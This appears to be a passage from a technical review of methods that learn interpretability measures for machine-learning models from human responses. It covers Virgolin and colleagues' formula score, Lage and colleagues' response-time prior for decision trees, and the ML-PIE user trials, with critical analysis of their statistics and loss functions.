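The case for training interpretability measures on performance is that interpretability is about understanding, so the measures should learn from what people can do. The experiments on meals and credit charts show that people's opinions can fail to reflect this performance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour, not what appeals to the people who build models, should define what is interpretable. Lage and colleagues (2018) trained on response time, and their simulations suggest that a few noisy measurements of the right quantity can be better than an exact measurement of the wrong one.

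The noise is a serious obstacle, though. In a pilot for the same project, response times varied so much between online workers that the method was not worth its cost, so the researchers switched to longer sessions with a small group of machine-learning researchers. Measuring accuracy also requires many answers. Suppose people answer 80 per cent of questions correctly with one formula and 70 per cent with another. Researchers would need about 290 independent answers for each formula to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 47 pairwise comparisons to detect that 70 per cent of people prefer one of the two.

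Performance also depends on the task, as the apartment experiments show. A program trained on how long people take to predict outputs will learn to produce models whose outputs are quick to predict, but those models may not help anyone catch a mistake. Judgements depend on the task too, as the reversal in the meal experiments shows. A performance test at least makes the choice of task explicit, whereas people asked which model is "easier to understand" each imagine their own task.

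Stated judgements could be useful even if they don't predict performance. A doctor who finds a model unpleasant to read may never use it, however well they would have done with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar argument about their visible two-feature model. It improved people's price estimates about as much as the other versions did, so decisions could improve overall if people were more willing to adopt it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to an AI's explanations, and recommend using such ratings alongside measures of performance.

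This argument assumes that people seek out the models they call easier. None of these experiments tested that, because participants had to use whatever model or explanation they received. Researchers who care about adoption could measure it directly, for instance by recording how often people open a model when they don't have to.

Greater use is not always an improvement either. The people who trusted the ingredient lists accepted more of the AI's errors, and the charts that made bias less noticeable led people to trust an unfair model more. A program that learned only from such reactions could become better at reassuring people without improving their understanding.

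People's judgements of how easy a model is to understand are best used as a quick substitute for measuring their performance, where someone has checked that the two agree. The decision-set experiments support this use for comparing the effort required by models of the same kind, such as rule sets that differ in length or in the number of new concepts. But how easy people find a model has been a poor guide to whether they can catch errors or recognise what they cannot infer from the model. A project that needs those abilities should test them on at least a sample of its models.

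## Learning one interpretability measure for everyone

Two research groups have pooled people's responses into a single interpretability measure. In their 2020 survey, Virgolin and colleagues tested whether people could answer questions about a formula, while Lage and colleagues timed people as they predicted a model's output. Both measures therefore rest mainly on performance, and neither group asked which of two models was easier to understand. The survey produced a score that a program can apply to any formula, whereas Lage and colleagues' method finds an interpretable model for one dataset and needs new human responses for each new dataset.

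### A survey condensed into 73 data points

Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas from four variables, a few constants, the arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They prepared 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half on simulatability and half on how a formula behaved as one variable varied over an interval. They advertised the survey in university departments, on Reddit and on Twitter. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight random questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

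That made 2,672 answers, or about 1.3 per question, which is too few to measure the interpretability of any one formula or to check whether two people agree about it. The researchers therefore reduced each formula to four features: its size, its number of operations, its number of non-arithmetic operations, and the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly contains another. They grouped the answers to all formulas with the same four values and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers. This left 73 groups, each with a target for the score to predict:

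target = share of correct answers × average confidence

Confidence is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an average of 3 out of 4 becomes two thirds. With that confidence and 80 per cent of answers correct, the target is 53 per cent.

Multiplying the two averages has some odd effects. A group of formulas that everyone answers correctly, but with the lowest confidence, gets a target of 0. A group on which everyone guesses with full confidence gets about 25 per cent, because each question has four options. The product also doesn't depend on whether the confident respondents were right. If half the respondents have full confidence, the other half have the lowest confidence, and only one half is right, the target is 25 per cent whichever half that is.

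The researchers also merged the two kinds of question, assuming that both were equally good signs of interpretability. A formula that is hard to calculate but whose behaviour is easy to describe therefore gets a middling target.

They then fitted a linear score to the 73 groups with an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients to avoid fitting noise. To test it, they predicted each group from a fit to the other 72. The score explained 54.5 per cent of the variation in the targets, with an average error of 26 per cent. (These figures give extra weight to groups with unusual targets.)

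Some of the unexplained half must be sampling noise, because the share of correct answers in a group of ten has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The rest could come from properties of formulas that the four features miss.

The fit is also to group averages, so it doesn't show how well the score predicts any one reader's answers. Virgolin and colleagues did not fit separate scores for experts and beginners, because they had too few respondents and an uneven spread of expertise. If experts cope much better with sines than beginners do, the score depends on the mix of experts and beginners who answered.

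### Scoring the long sum and the nested logarithm

The table breaks down the scores of the two formulas in the running example:

| | Long sum | Nested logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Size | −0.2 × 15 = −3.0 | −0.2 × 5 = −1.0 |
| Operations | −0.5 × 7 = −3.5 | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | −3.4 × 2 = −6.8 |
| Consecutive nestings | 0 | −4.5 × 1 = −4.5 |
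| Score | 72.6 | 65.3 |

The second formula loses 13.8 points, 11.3 of them because its operations are logarithms and are nested. Length lowers the score much less. Adding a term such as 2x₅ to the long sum adds four parts, two of them operations, and lowers the score by 1.8. With four such terms added, the sum would have eight inputs and 31 parts and still score 65.4, slightly higher than a formula with 5 parts.

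There are three reasons to doubt this result. The 7.3-point gap between the original formulas is much smaller than the score's average error. The survey contained no logarithms, so the score relies on the assumption that they are as hard as the non-arithmetic operations that people did see. The score also does not include the number of different inputs in a formula, which was one reason for preferring the nested logarithm.

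The score is also too high for very long formulas. Virgolin and colleagues excluded formulas of more than 100 parts from their later searches because nobody could interpret them. Yet a formula with 99 parts and only arithmetic operations would score about 35, within the range of targets in the survey.

### Searching with the learned score

To test whether the score was useful, Virgolin and colleagues built it into genetic programming for symbolic regression. The program searched for formulas with both low error and a high score. Each run produced a set of formulas in which any formula that beat another on one goal did worse on the other. A second version of the program used formula size instead of the score. The researchers ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five synthetic and eight real, and measured errors on data that neither version had used.

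They compared formulas at the same position in each set. Near the accurate end, the formulas from the score-guided search had significantly lower errors on nine datasets. (The paper's text gives a total of 12, but its tables list 13.) A quarter of the way along, they had lower errors on seven. Halfway along, the size-guided search did better on a yacht dataset.

However, the same position does not mean the same interpretability. The table shows medians for two of the nine datasets. A program that always predicts the average would have an error of 1, and "points lost" is how far the formula falls below the starting value of 79.1.

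| | Score-guided | Size-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Heating needs of buildings: error | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Parts | 13 | 8 |
| Points lost | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| Noise from aerofoils: error | 0.519 | 0.586 |
| Parts | 13 | 5 |
| Points lost | 5.5 | 2.3 |

For the heating data, the score-guided formulas were longer but more accurate and better by the learned score. For the aerofoil data, they were more accurate but longer and worse by the learned score. Judging by the published medians, six of the nine datasets follow the heating pattern and three follow the aerofoil pattern.

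The gain in accuracy may also have little to do with people's answers. Virgolin and colleagues attribute it to diversity among the formulas. The score depends on four properties of a formula, whereas size depends on only one, so more kinds of formula can survive and the search is less likely to settle too early on a poor solution. If so, a score with coefficients the researchers made up might have done as well. They did not test one, though they concede that size is a simplistic baseline and that any measure that penalises non-arithmetic operations might produce more readable formulas.

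The researchers inspected the resulting formulas themselves and did not test them on new respondents. The score-guided formulas typically had fewer non-arithmetic operations and fewer nestings, which the score rewards. The researchers judged the most complex of them to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the size-guided search. The experiment therefore shows that a score learned from people can guide a search, but not that people understand the resulting formulas better.

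### Later uses of the score

The score is easy to reuse because it needs only four counts. The researchers' software, *pyNSGP*, offers it as an optional replacement for size. Nadizar and colleagues report that *Evolutionary Learning of Interpretable Decision Trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2023) uses it in a method that builds trees for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The survey had tested only formulas, and Virgolin and colleagues had mentioned decision trees as future work.

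The most informative later test comes from Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*. They ran genetic programming on six datasets with different measures of complexity as the second goal. One version used the 2020 score, and another used its four features as separate goals, without the coefficients. They then picked the most interpretable solutions for each dataset, sometimes naming two.

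For four of the six datasets, they chose a solution from the version with separate features, and for three, they chose one from the version that simply counted operations. They never chose one from the version with the combined score. On the building-heating data, that version's best formula contained no inputs, so it would predict the same value for every building. Such a formula is useless, even though it is easy to understand and scores well.

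This is limited evidence, and it counts more against the coefficients than against the features. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues were the only judges, and they considered training error and the choice of inputs as well as readability. They also could not tell whether the formula itself needed improving or whether the search worked better because it kept the four goals separate. Counting only non-arithmetic operations, or only nestings, produced formulas too big to analyse, although these two features have the largest coefficients in the score. Adding arithmetic to a formula raises neither count, so these counts don't stop it from growing.

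By 2024, Nadizar and colleagues were also using the score as a simulated user, a rule that answers pairwise comparisons in place of a person, and as a starting point for programs that learn one user's preferences. A simulated user is convenient for experiments because it can answer any number of comparisons consistently. But a program that learned to imitate this one perfectly would also copy its mistakes, including its failure to account for the number of inputs.

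Other researchers have since assessed how interpretable formulas are without training a score on human responses, as in the 2022 symbolic regression competition and Yu and colleagues' Effective Information Criterion.

### Interpretability as a prior over models

Lage and colleagues started from a standard idea in statistics, which is to choose the model M with the largest value of

p(data | M) × p(M)

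The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the data are if the model is right. The second, the prior, is how much weight the model gets before anyone looks at the data. Statisticians often use the prior to favour simple models, for instance by penalising large coefficients. Lage and colleagues replaced such penalties with a measurement of how quickly people could use the model.

Computers can calculate the likelihood cheaply, but every value of the prior requires a study with human participants. The method therefore leaves people until after the computer has narrowed the field:

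1. **Collect accurate models.** For each dataset that used decision trees, the researchers trained 500 varied trees that passed an accuracy threshold. They treated all models above the threshold as equally good, so only the prior could separate them. For data on edible and poisonous mushrooms the threshold was 95 per cent, and a tree that misjudged one mushroom in twenty counted as no worse than a perfect one.
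2. **Measure response time.** Participants see a tree and the facts about one case, and work out the tree's prediction. The score for that case is a fixed maximum time minus the average time people take, or 0 if they exceed the maximum. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over a sample of cases. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds on average scores 40.
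3. **Estimate the untested models.** A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones, estimates each remaining tree's response time and how uncertain that estimate is. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to the same degree.
4. **Choose the next model.** The method picks the untested tree with the lowest value of (estimated time − uncertainty). Suppose that the estimate is 25 seconds for one tree, with an uncertainty of 2, and 28 for another, with an uncertainty of 8. The values are 23 and 20, so people test the second tree next, because it might turn out to be much quicker.

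The last three steps repeat until the budget for human participants runs out. The method then returns the best model that people have tested.

For models that nobody can read in full, such as neural networks, Lage and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to the model's behaviour around each case for participants to use. This works only near a boundary where the model's prediction changes, and cases far from any boundary automatically get the maximum score. A network with a very complicated boundary could therefore score well if few cases lay near it. The researchers tested this version only in simulations.

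### What the simulations tested

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations with four proxies for human response time: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average length of the path from the top of the tree to a prediction, and the average number of distinct features on that path. The first simulation showed how much the choice of best model depends on the proxy, so optimising the wrong one may miss the model that people would find easiest.

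In a second simulation, they compared the right proxy calculated from only a few cases with the wrong proxy calculated from 1,000. The right proxy could identify good models more reliably despite the smaller sample. This is the main argument for asking people at all, since nobody can time them on thousands of cases.

However, the simulation's only source of error was the choice of cases. Real response times also vary because some people read faster, lose concentration or misunderstand the task. The number of measurements researchers need therefore depends on how much people vary.

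### The abandoned pilot

Lage and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to recruit participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The method chooses each model only after people have responded to the previous one. It would have been hard to bring the same workers back each time, so each model needed a new group. In the pilot, workers earned $2 for answering 16 questions about one of two trees.

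| | Medium paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Workers after exclusions | 33 | 24 |
| Mean response time | 31.6 s | 30.9 s |
| Standard error of the mean | 3.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Median response time | 26.9 s | 30.3 s |

The tree with long paths had a slightly lower mean time but a higher median time, so the choice of average would have determined which tree counted as more interpretable. The difference between the means is also compatible with either tree being about 7 seconds quicker.

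The standard errors imply that individual workers' times had a standard deviation of roughly 15 seconds. Lage and colleagues would have needed about 140 workers per tree to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-second difference between two trees. With the pilot's groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 11 seconds. Even with groups the size of the pilot's, they estimated that one complete search would cost around $1,000, and they abandoned the plan.

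They instead had graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning each take every quiz in a search. This makes comparisons between trees more precise because a slow reader is slow on every tree, so that slowness cancels out. For example, if times on two trees had the same spread as in the pilot and a correlation of 0.8, about 30 people taking both quizzes could detect the 5-second difference that would otherwise need 280. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but any high correlation would greatly reduce the number of people needed.

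Testing machine-learning researchers made the results less general. They read decision trees fluently, and the tree they use fastest may not be the one a nurse or a loan officer uses fastest. Part of the variation that made the pilot so expensive probably came from real differences between readers, which a measure for everyone has to average over. Testing a small group of similar people reduces that variation but doesn't show what the wider population would do. Lage and colleagues concluded that researchers should run such studies with the people who will use the models, who are also likely to be more patient than online workers.

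### Mushrooms and census incomes

The researchers completed two searches with this group. Nine people took part in the search on the mushroom data, and seven in the search on census data, where the trees predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each search tested ten trees, with eight questions per tree, and everyone answered more than 85 per cent of the questions correctly.

Average response times fell as the searches went on, to about the same level as for trees that were best by one of the proxies. The method had no access to the proxies, but the trees it selected also improved by those measures. It ultimately chose a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one with few features for the census data.

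Practice could explain some of the improvement, because people always saw the later trees after the earlier ones. To check, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became only about 2 seconds faster, which was small compared with the differences between trees. But one person's results can't show how much the others improved with practice. The differences between trees were also not statistically significant with so few participants.

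Lage and colleagues suggest that different kinds of simplicity matter to users on different datasets. This is plausible because even a short tree may be tiring to read if its features are unfamiliar. But two searches are weak evidence. One matched two of the four proxies and the other matched one, and random matches would also have had no proxy in common about half the time.

The candidate trees may also have differed between the datasets. If the accurate trees for one dataset varied widely in depth but hardly in their number of features, a search could make progress only on depth. The Gaussian process may also have contributed, because it compared trees by the features they relied on and had no direct information about their size. In their abstract, Lage and colleagues extend the suggestion to different tasks, but participants in both searches did the same task, predicting a tree's output.

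A better test would repeat each search several times with new participants and new starting trees. If context matters, searches should end with similar trees only when they use the same dataset. The test would also need trees with the same range of depths and feature counts for both datasets, so that the result of each search depended on people's response times rather than on which trees were available.

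## Learning a separate measure for each user

A separate measure for each user can follow that person's preferences instead of averaging over readers who disagree. The gain could be large, because in the packing study, differences in how people weighed the same properties explained about as much of the variation in their answers as their shared preferences did. But the program would have to learn each measure from one person's answers, and few people will answer hundreds of questions about formulas.

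In 2021, Virgolin and colleagues introduced Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE), the main attempt to learn a separate interpretability measure for each user when the models are formulas. In their trial, students slightly preferred the formulas tailored to them. Nadizar and colleagues, a team with three of the same members, tested a more general version in 2024, but students tended to prefer the formulas produced without a personal measure.

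### How ML-PIE works

The user supplies a dataset, and genetic programming evolves a population of 256 formulas with at most 25 parts each. The search aims for low error on the data and a high score from an estimator, a neural network that predicts the user's judgements of interpretability. While the search runs, the user sees pairs of formulas and clicks on the more interpretable one in each pair. Each click updates the estimator and so affects which formulas survive. After 50 generations, or about ten minutes, the user receives a set of formulas ranging from the most accurate to the most interpretable.

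Because people answer during the search, they judge the kinds of formula it is producing. If they judged a sample beforehand, they might waste effort on formulas unlike any the search later finds. However, the search doesn't wait for answers, so a slow user may have little influence on it.

The estimator doesn't read the formula itself. It receives six features, which for the running example are:

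| Feature | Long sum | Nested logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 | 5 |
| Operations | 7 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Most consecutive nestings of non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 1 |
| Constants | 4 | 0 |
| Different inputs | 4 | 2 |

The 2020 score used much the same features as those in the first four rows. The last two rows also let the estimator learn that a user prefers the nested logarithm because it has fewer inputs. But any two formulas with the same six features get the same score. For example, ln(x³) and (ln x)³ each have one input, one cube and one logarithm, although only ln(x³) simplifies, to 3 ln x.

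The estimator learns in four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** Before the user answers anything, the network trains on the 2020 scores of 100 random formulas, usually for three to six passes. Its first estimates are then better than random, even if the user hardly responds.
2. **Measuring uncertainty.** The network has three hidden layers of 100 units. A technique called dropout switches off a random quarter of the units whenever the network makes a prediction, so repeated predictions for the same formula differ. The average of ten predictions is the formula's score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.
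3. **Choosing the question.** The system shows the user the formulas with the most uncertain scores.
4. **Updating.** The user's choice changes the network so that the chosen formula scores higher relative to the other.

Virgolin and colleagues tested this design with answers computed from the 2020 score instead of answers from a user. The network learned faster when the questions were about formulas for which its predictions were uncertain. It also learned faster from comparisons than a similar network did from numerical scores, but they gave the comparison network twice as many answers because they reasoned that comparing formulas takes a person less effort than scoring them.

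### What the loss rewards

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when its output disagrees with the data. ML-PIE's estimator gives each formula a score ψ. The last step in calculating ψ is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps it between −1 and 1. For a comparison between two formulas, the loss is

loss = l × (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

where l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if they chose the second. If the chosen formula scores 0.6 and the other 0.2, the loss is −0.4. The order is already right, but the loss would fall to −2 if the scores moved to 1 and −1, so training continues to push them apart.

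Neither paper on ML-PIE works out which scores minimise the total loss, but they can be found by adding up the losses. Each win subtracts a formula's score, ψ, from the total, and each defeat adds it. The total loss is therefore minus the sum of (wins − defeats) × ψ over all the formulas. A network flexible enough to give each formula any score would minimise this by giving 1 to every formula with more wins than defeats and −1 to every formula with more defeats than wins.

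Suppose that a user consistently ranks four formulas A, B, C, D and compares all six pairs:

| Formula | Wins | Defeats | Wins minus defeats | Score that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The total loss is −8. Evenly spaced scores of 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1 would put all four formulas in the right order, but would give a higher loss of −6.7. The loss therefore favours splitting the formulas into two groups, which discards the user's answers that A is better than B and C is better than D.

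The result can be worse if some pairs come up more often than others. If the same user prefers A to B twice, C to D twice and B to C once, B has one win and two defeats, while C has two wins and one defeat. The best scores are then −1 for B and 1 for C, even though the user preferred B to C when comparing them directly and never contradicted themselves.

A common alternative is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. This loss falls more and more slowly as a gap in the right direction widens. With the same score limits and the same six comparisons, it is lowest when the scores are about 1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1, which keeps all four formulas in order.

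In practice, ML-PIE's network doesn't reach the minimum, because it gets perhaps a hundred answers and each one changes it only slightly. It also gives similar scores to formulas with similar features, so it can't easily score B at 1 and C at −1 if they are nearly alike. Its scores will tend to rise gradually from the kinds of formula that usually lose to the kinds that usually win, which gives a usable ranking. The search mostly uses the order of the scores, so small gaps are enough. But with a more flexible network and much more training, the scores could move closer to the two groups, even if the user never made a mistake.

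### The 2021 trial

Virgolin and colleagues recruited 61 engineering students from the University of Trieste in Italy and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The students completed 49 runs on Boston house-price data and 45 on German credit data, where the formulas predict whether an applicant should get credit. The researchers did not tell the students what the inputs meant, so the students judged the formulas only as algebra.

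In about half of the runs, the student gave at least 100 answers. Before each answer, the system recorded which formula the estimator ranked higher. The estimator's mispredictions were quite rare, and its uncertainty fell quickly.

These are weaker signs of learning than they seem. The estimator had already been trained on the 2020 score, and the screen showed the size of each formula. A fixed rule such as "choose the shorter formula" might also have predicted most of the answers, but the paper doesn't test one. The uncertainty could have fallen partly because the tanh function flattens near its limits. An input that varies between −0.5 and 0.5 changes the score by 0.92, while one that varies between 1.5 and 2.5 changes it by only 0.08. An estimator can therefore seem more certain just because its scores have become more extreme.

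Personalisation also made the formulas somewhat less accurate. On the Boston data, formulas halfway between the most accurate and the most interpretable had an average test error of 28.9 with the personal estimator, 25.0 with the 2020 score and 24.2 with size. Differences elsewhere were mostly small. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the loss to noise, since dropout makes the scores vary and the estimator keeps changing during the search.

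At the end of each run, the student compared formulas from that run with formulas from earlier runs that had used the 2020 score or size. The formulas in each pair were similarly accurate, and the student didn't know which run each came from. Halfway along the range, the measure used to guide the search hardly mattered. The table shows approximate results for more complex formulas, 30 per cent of the way from the accurate end. Positive numbers are the margin, in percentage points, by which students favoured the personal formula.

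| Rival measure | Boston house prices | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 score | 15 | 10 |
| Size | 20 | −7 |

None of these margins is clear evidence of a preference. If each run supplied one choice per comparison, a margin of up to about 28 points could easily arise by chance. Virgolin and colleagues report no significance test for this part of the trial and call the preference marginal.

They have a reasonable explanation for why size did better than the personal measure on the German data. Simple sums of a few inputs already predicted credit decisions fairly well, so logarithms and other harder operations offered little benefit in the search. When formulas differ mainly in length, a personal measure adds little to a count of their parts.

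The formulas also contained redundant parts that a person might have removed. One from the Boston runs was (x₁₂/x₁₂) × (x₁₂ + x₁₂ − x₅), which equals 2x₁₂ − x₅ whenever x₁₂ isn't zero. Virgolin and colleagues chose not to simplify formulas, partly because the user would then have seen a different formula from the one the estimator scored. Some answers may therefore reflect whether a student noticed that parts of a formula cancelled out.

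### How different the learned measures were

To see whether users had different ideas of interpretability, Virgolin and colleagues had every trained estimator rank about 9,000 formulas from all the runs. They compared the rankings using the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each formula moves between two rankings. They scaled it so that identical rankings score 0, random ones average 1 and reversed ones score 1.5.

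Two users' estimators were 0.13 apart on average. With 9,000 formulas, a typical formula therefore moved about 390 places between their rankings, compared with 3,000 for random rankings. The estimators were further from the 2020 score (0.20) and from size (0.25) than from each other. Some pairs of users were much further apart than average, which the researchers took as support for personal measures.

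A footrule of 0.13 also means that two estimators order only between 4 and 9 per cent of all pairs differently, whereas two people in the experiment by Yu and colleagues disagreed about 27 to 32 per cent of pairs of formulas. This is partly because Yu and colleagues matched their formulas for length, while many of the 9,000 formulas must have differed greatly in size.

The figures also measure different things. Yu and colleagues compared people's answers, while the footrule compares the estimators that people's answers helped to train. Several features of the training affect how far apart the estimators end up:

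- The warm-up makes them more alike, because they all begin by learning the same score. A student who hardly answered would be left with an estimator close to this starting point, and would seem to agree with everyone else who did the same.
- Having only six features also makes them more alike, since the estimators can't represent any preference that depends on something else.
- Random starting weights, dropout and the order of the questions make them less alike. Two estimators could differ even if they had learned from the same person's answers.

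The average distance of 0.13 could therefore understate or overstate how much the students disagreed. The estimators were closer to each other than to the 2020 score, but this doesn't show that the students shared a different idea of interpretability. A brief warm-up would copy the score imperfectly, so the estimators may have shared some errors before any student answered a question.

Training several estimators on one student's answers would show how much of the distance between estimators is noise. The trial's existing data may allow a better test, because at least 33 students seem to have completed runs on both datasets and so trained two estimators each. If the estimators learned lasting personal preferences, two from the same student should be closer together than two from different students. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

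The estimators' tendency to sort formulas into two groups was not severe. If every estimator had only divided the formulas into a better and a worse half, with ties broken at random, the estimators for users with identical preferences would still have been about 0.5 apart. The actual estimators were 0.13 apart, so they must have agreed on much of the order within each half as well.

### Simulated users

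The six features work only for formulas. In the 2024 study, Nadizar and colleagues wanted a system that could also handle models such as decision trees, so they replaced the features with more general descriptions, called encodings. The encodings treat a formula as a tree, with the operation carried out last at the top and the inputs and constants at the ends of the branches. The table shows how many numbers each encoding needs for the Boston data, which has 13 inputs, when trees have up to four levels.

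| Encoding | What it records | Numbers per formula |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | How often each operation, each input and any constant appears, plus three facts about the shape of the tree | 24 |
| Level-wise counts | The same counts for each level separately, plus the three facts about shape | 87 |
| One-hot | Exactly what occupies each position in the tree | 315 |

Counts can't distinguish ln(x³) from (ln x)³. The larger encodings can, because they record the level of each operation, but the network then has much more to learn from the same answers.

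The researchers tested the encodings on simulated users that followed different rules. One preferred the smaller formula, and another chose according to the 2020 score. Others subtracted a randomly chosen penalty for each part of a formula, and these penalties were likely to be larger for logarithms than for additions. In the most complicated version, the penalty also depended on the part's exact position in the tree.

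With up to 150 answers, counts generally gave the best results, although the differences between encodings were not statistically significant. The one-hot encoding could learn the most complicated rule better than counts, but only with many more answers.

Asking about the most uncertain formulas, which had helped in 2021, was usually no better than choosing formulas at random. In a longer test with up to 1,000 answers, it overtook random choice only after 200 to 400 answers, which would take 20 to 40 minutes at the 2021 students' pace of roughly 100 answers in ten minutes. It probably doesn't help sooner because a network with many inputs and little training gives poor estimates of which of its scores are unreliable.

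Nadizar and colleagues tried two ways of warming up the network. One trained it on 20 pairs labelled by the 2020 score, and the other on 20 pairs that each contained an equation from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and a randomly lengthened version of it. Both helped at first, but a network without any warm-up caught up after 20 to 25 answers.

They then connected the estimator to the search. The rule the simulated user followed affected the formulas' accuracy in most comparisons, so someone whose preferences rule out useful operations may need a longer search to find an accurate formula. The timing of the answers made no significant difference, whether the user answered every 5 seconds throughout, every 8 seconds in the first half of the search and every 2 seconds in the second, or the reverse.

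Nadizar and colleagues describe the search as robust to "inconsistent users", but these users were inconsistent only in how often they answered. They always followed their rule, so they never contradicted themselves, changed their minds or clicked carelessly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ML-PIE can cope with the inconsistent judgements that people make about models.

The simulated users also answered often. One answer every 5 seconds comes to 120 in a ten-minute search, and the users who changed pace would give nearly 190 if the two halves took equally long. The experiment had no condition in which the estimator received only the warm-up, so it can't show how much those answers improved the search.

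### The 2024 trial

Nadizar and colleagues tested the settings that had worked best in the simulations with 42 computer science and engineering students from Trieste, who received no reward. The students did one run on the Boston data and one on the heating needs of buildings. They gave only about 50 answers per run, and the estimator often predicted those answers wrongly. The researchers call its error rate relatively large and compare it with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

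In the blind test at the end, students tended to prefer formulas from searches that had used the 2020 score or size. The trial differed from the one in 2021 in many ways at once:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 61 | 42 |
| Typical answers per run | About 100 | About 50 |
| Numbers describing each formula | 6 | 24 (Boston) or 19 (heating) |
| Choice of questions | Most uncertain formulas | Random formulas |
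| Warm-up | 100 random formulas | 20 random pairs |
| Position of the formulas in the blind test, from the accurate end | 30% and 50% | 5% and 25% |
| Preference in the blind test | Slightly for the personal formulas | For the non-personal formulas |

Nadizar and colleagues count four features in the 2021 version, but the 2021 paper lists six. Either way, the newer estimator had to learn several times as much as the 2021 version from half as many answers.

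The last two rows of the table make the 2021 result less convincing. In that trial, users preferred personal formulas only among the more complex ones. The 2024 test used even more accurate formulas, which are usually more complex, so a real advantage should have been easier to see. Either the 2021 preference was partly chance, or the 2024 estimator was too poor to reproduce it.

### Why the second trial went badly

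The shortage of answers is the best-supported explanation. In the simulations, the estimator typically needed at least 50 answers to rank formulas well, even though the simulated users never made mistakes. Nadizar and colleagues also report that students who gave many answers tended to prefer their personal formulas. This fits the explanation, but the students chose how many answers to give. Those who gave more may have been more careful or more interested in formulas, so the extra answers may not have caused the difference.

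The new encoding probably made the shortage worse. It counts each input separately, so 13 of its 24 numbers for the Boston data record which inputs appear and how often. This may matter to someone who knows that one input is the crime rate, but a student who sees only x₅ and x₁₂ has little reason to prefer one to the other, and the network has to learn from 50 answers that the difference doesn't matter.

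Low engagement is a separate problem from having few answers. An unpaid student who has lost interest may keep clicking without reading, and those answers make the estimate less accurate rather than just adding no information. Nadizar and colleagues mention that the students received no reward and were not experts on the data.

Ordinary inconsistency alone is unlikely to bring a perfect estimator close to coin-tossing. Earlier estimates for packing solutions and formulas suggest that people contradict their own underlying order 14 to 20 per cent of the time. An estimator that had learned this order perfectly would mispredict the same share of their answers, well below the 50 per cent expected from coin-tossing. The students may have contradicted themselves more often, though, because formulas that survive in the same search tend to resemble each other, and similar formulas are harder to choose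 between.

The recorded answers could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could check how often the students chose the shorter formula, or the one with the better 2020 score. If a simple rule like these predicts the choices well, the students were answering coherently and the estimator failed to learn from their answers. Otherwise, the students may have been answering almost at random or by more personal criteria. Showing students a few pairs twice would distinguish those two possibilities, but neither trial's plan included this.

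### Other ways for users to guide a search

Researchers have also looked for ways to get more information from each action by the user. In 2022, Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Regression from Multi-Format Human-Preference Feedbacks*, presented a system in which a neural network builds formulas piece by piece, following a grammar that limits how the pieces can fit together. It earns a reward of 1/(1 + error) for each formula, where the error is the mean squared error, so a perfect fit earns 1. Users can guide it in three ways:

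- They sort formulas into "best", "average" and "bad", and the system treats every formula in a higher category as better than every formula in a lower one.
- They compare pairs, with the option of choosing both formulas or neither.
- They write a formula of their own to improve on one from the system, which then counts theirs as the better of the two.

The network then becomes more likely to produce formulas like the ones the user preferred. Sorting is efficient because a user who puts nine formulas into three equal groups gives the system 27 comparisons with nine decisions. But one mistake can produce several wrong comparisons. If the user accidentally puts one of the three bad formulas among the best, the system wrongly records it as better than all three average ones. Like ratings and rankings, sorting can't reveal circular preferences.

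This system doesn't learn a measure of interpretability. Users see how well each formula fits the data, and may prefer one because it fits well or because it agrees with what they know about the subject. Crochepierre and colleagues describe possible uses, including one with simulated data from an electrical power network, but did not test the system with users.

Later interactive systems for symbolic regression also focus on what users know or want to explore. Tian, Zhou and colleagues found in *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that letting people help design the formula improved their system's performance on real cases. *rEGGression* (2025) is a tool that lets users explore alternative formulas themselves. Such a tool doesn't need an estimator to learn users' preferences, but users have to do more of the searching.

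### Personal versions of an additive model

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent successor to ML-PIE, personalises a different kind of model, the generalized additive model. This kind of model has a separate curve for the effect of each input and adds the effects together, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. The researchers prepared 92 versions of a model that predicts demand for rental bikes. The versions differed in which inputs they used, how detailed the curves were, how many pairs of inputs they included and whether some curves could only rise or only fall.

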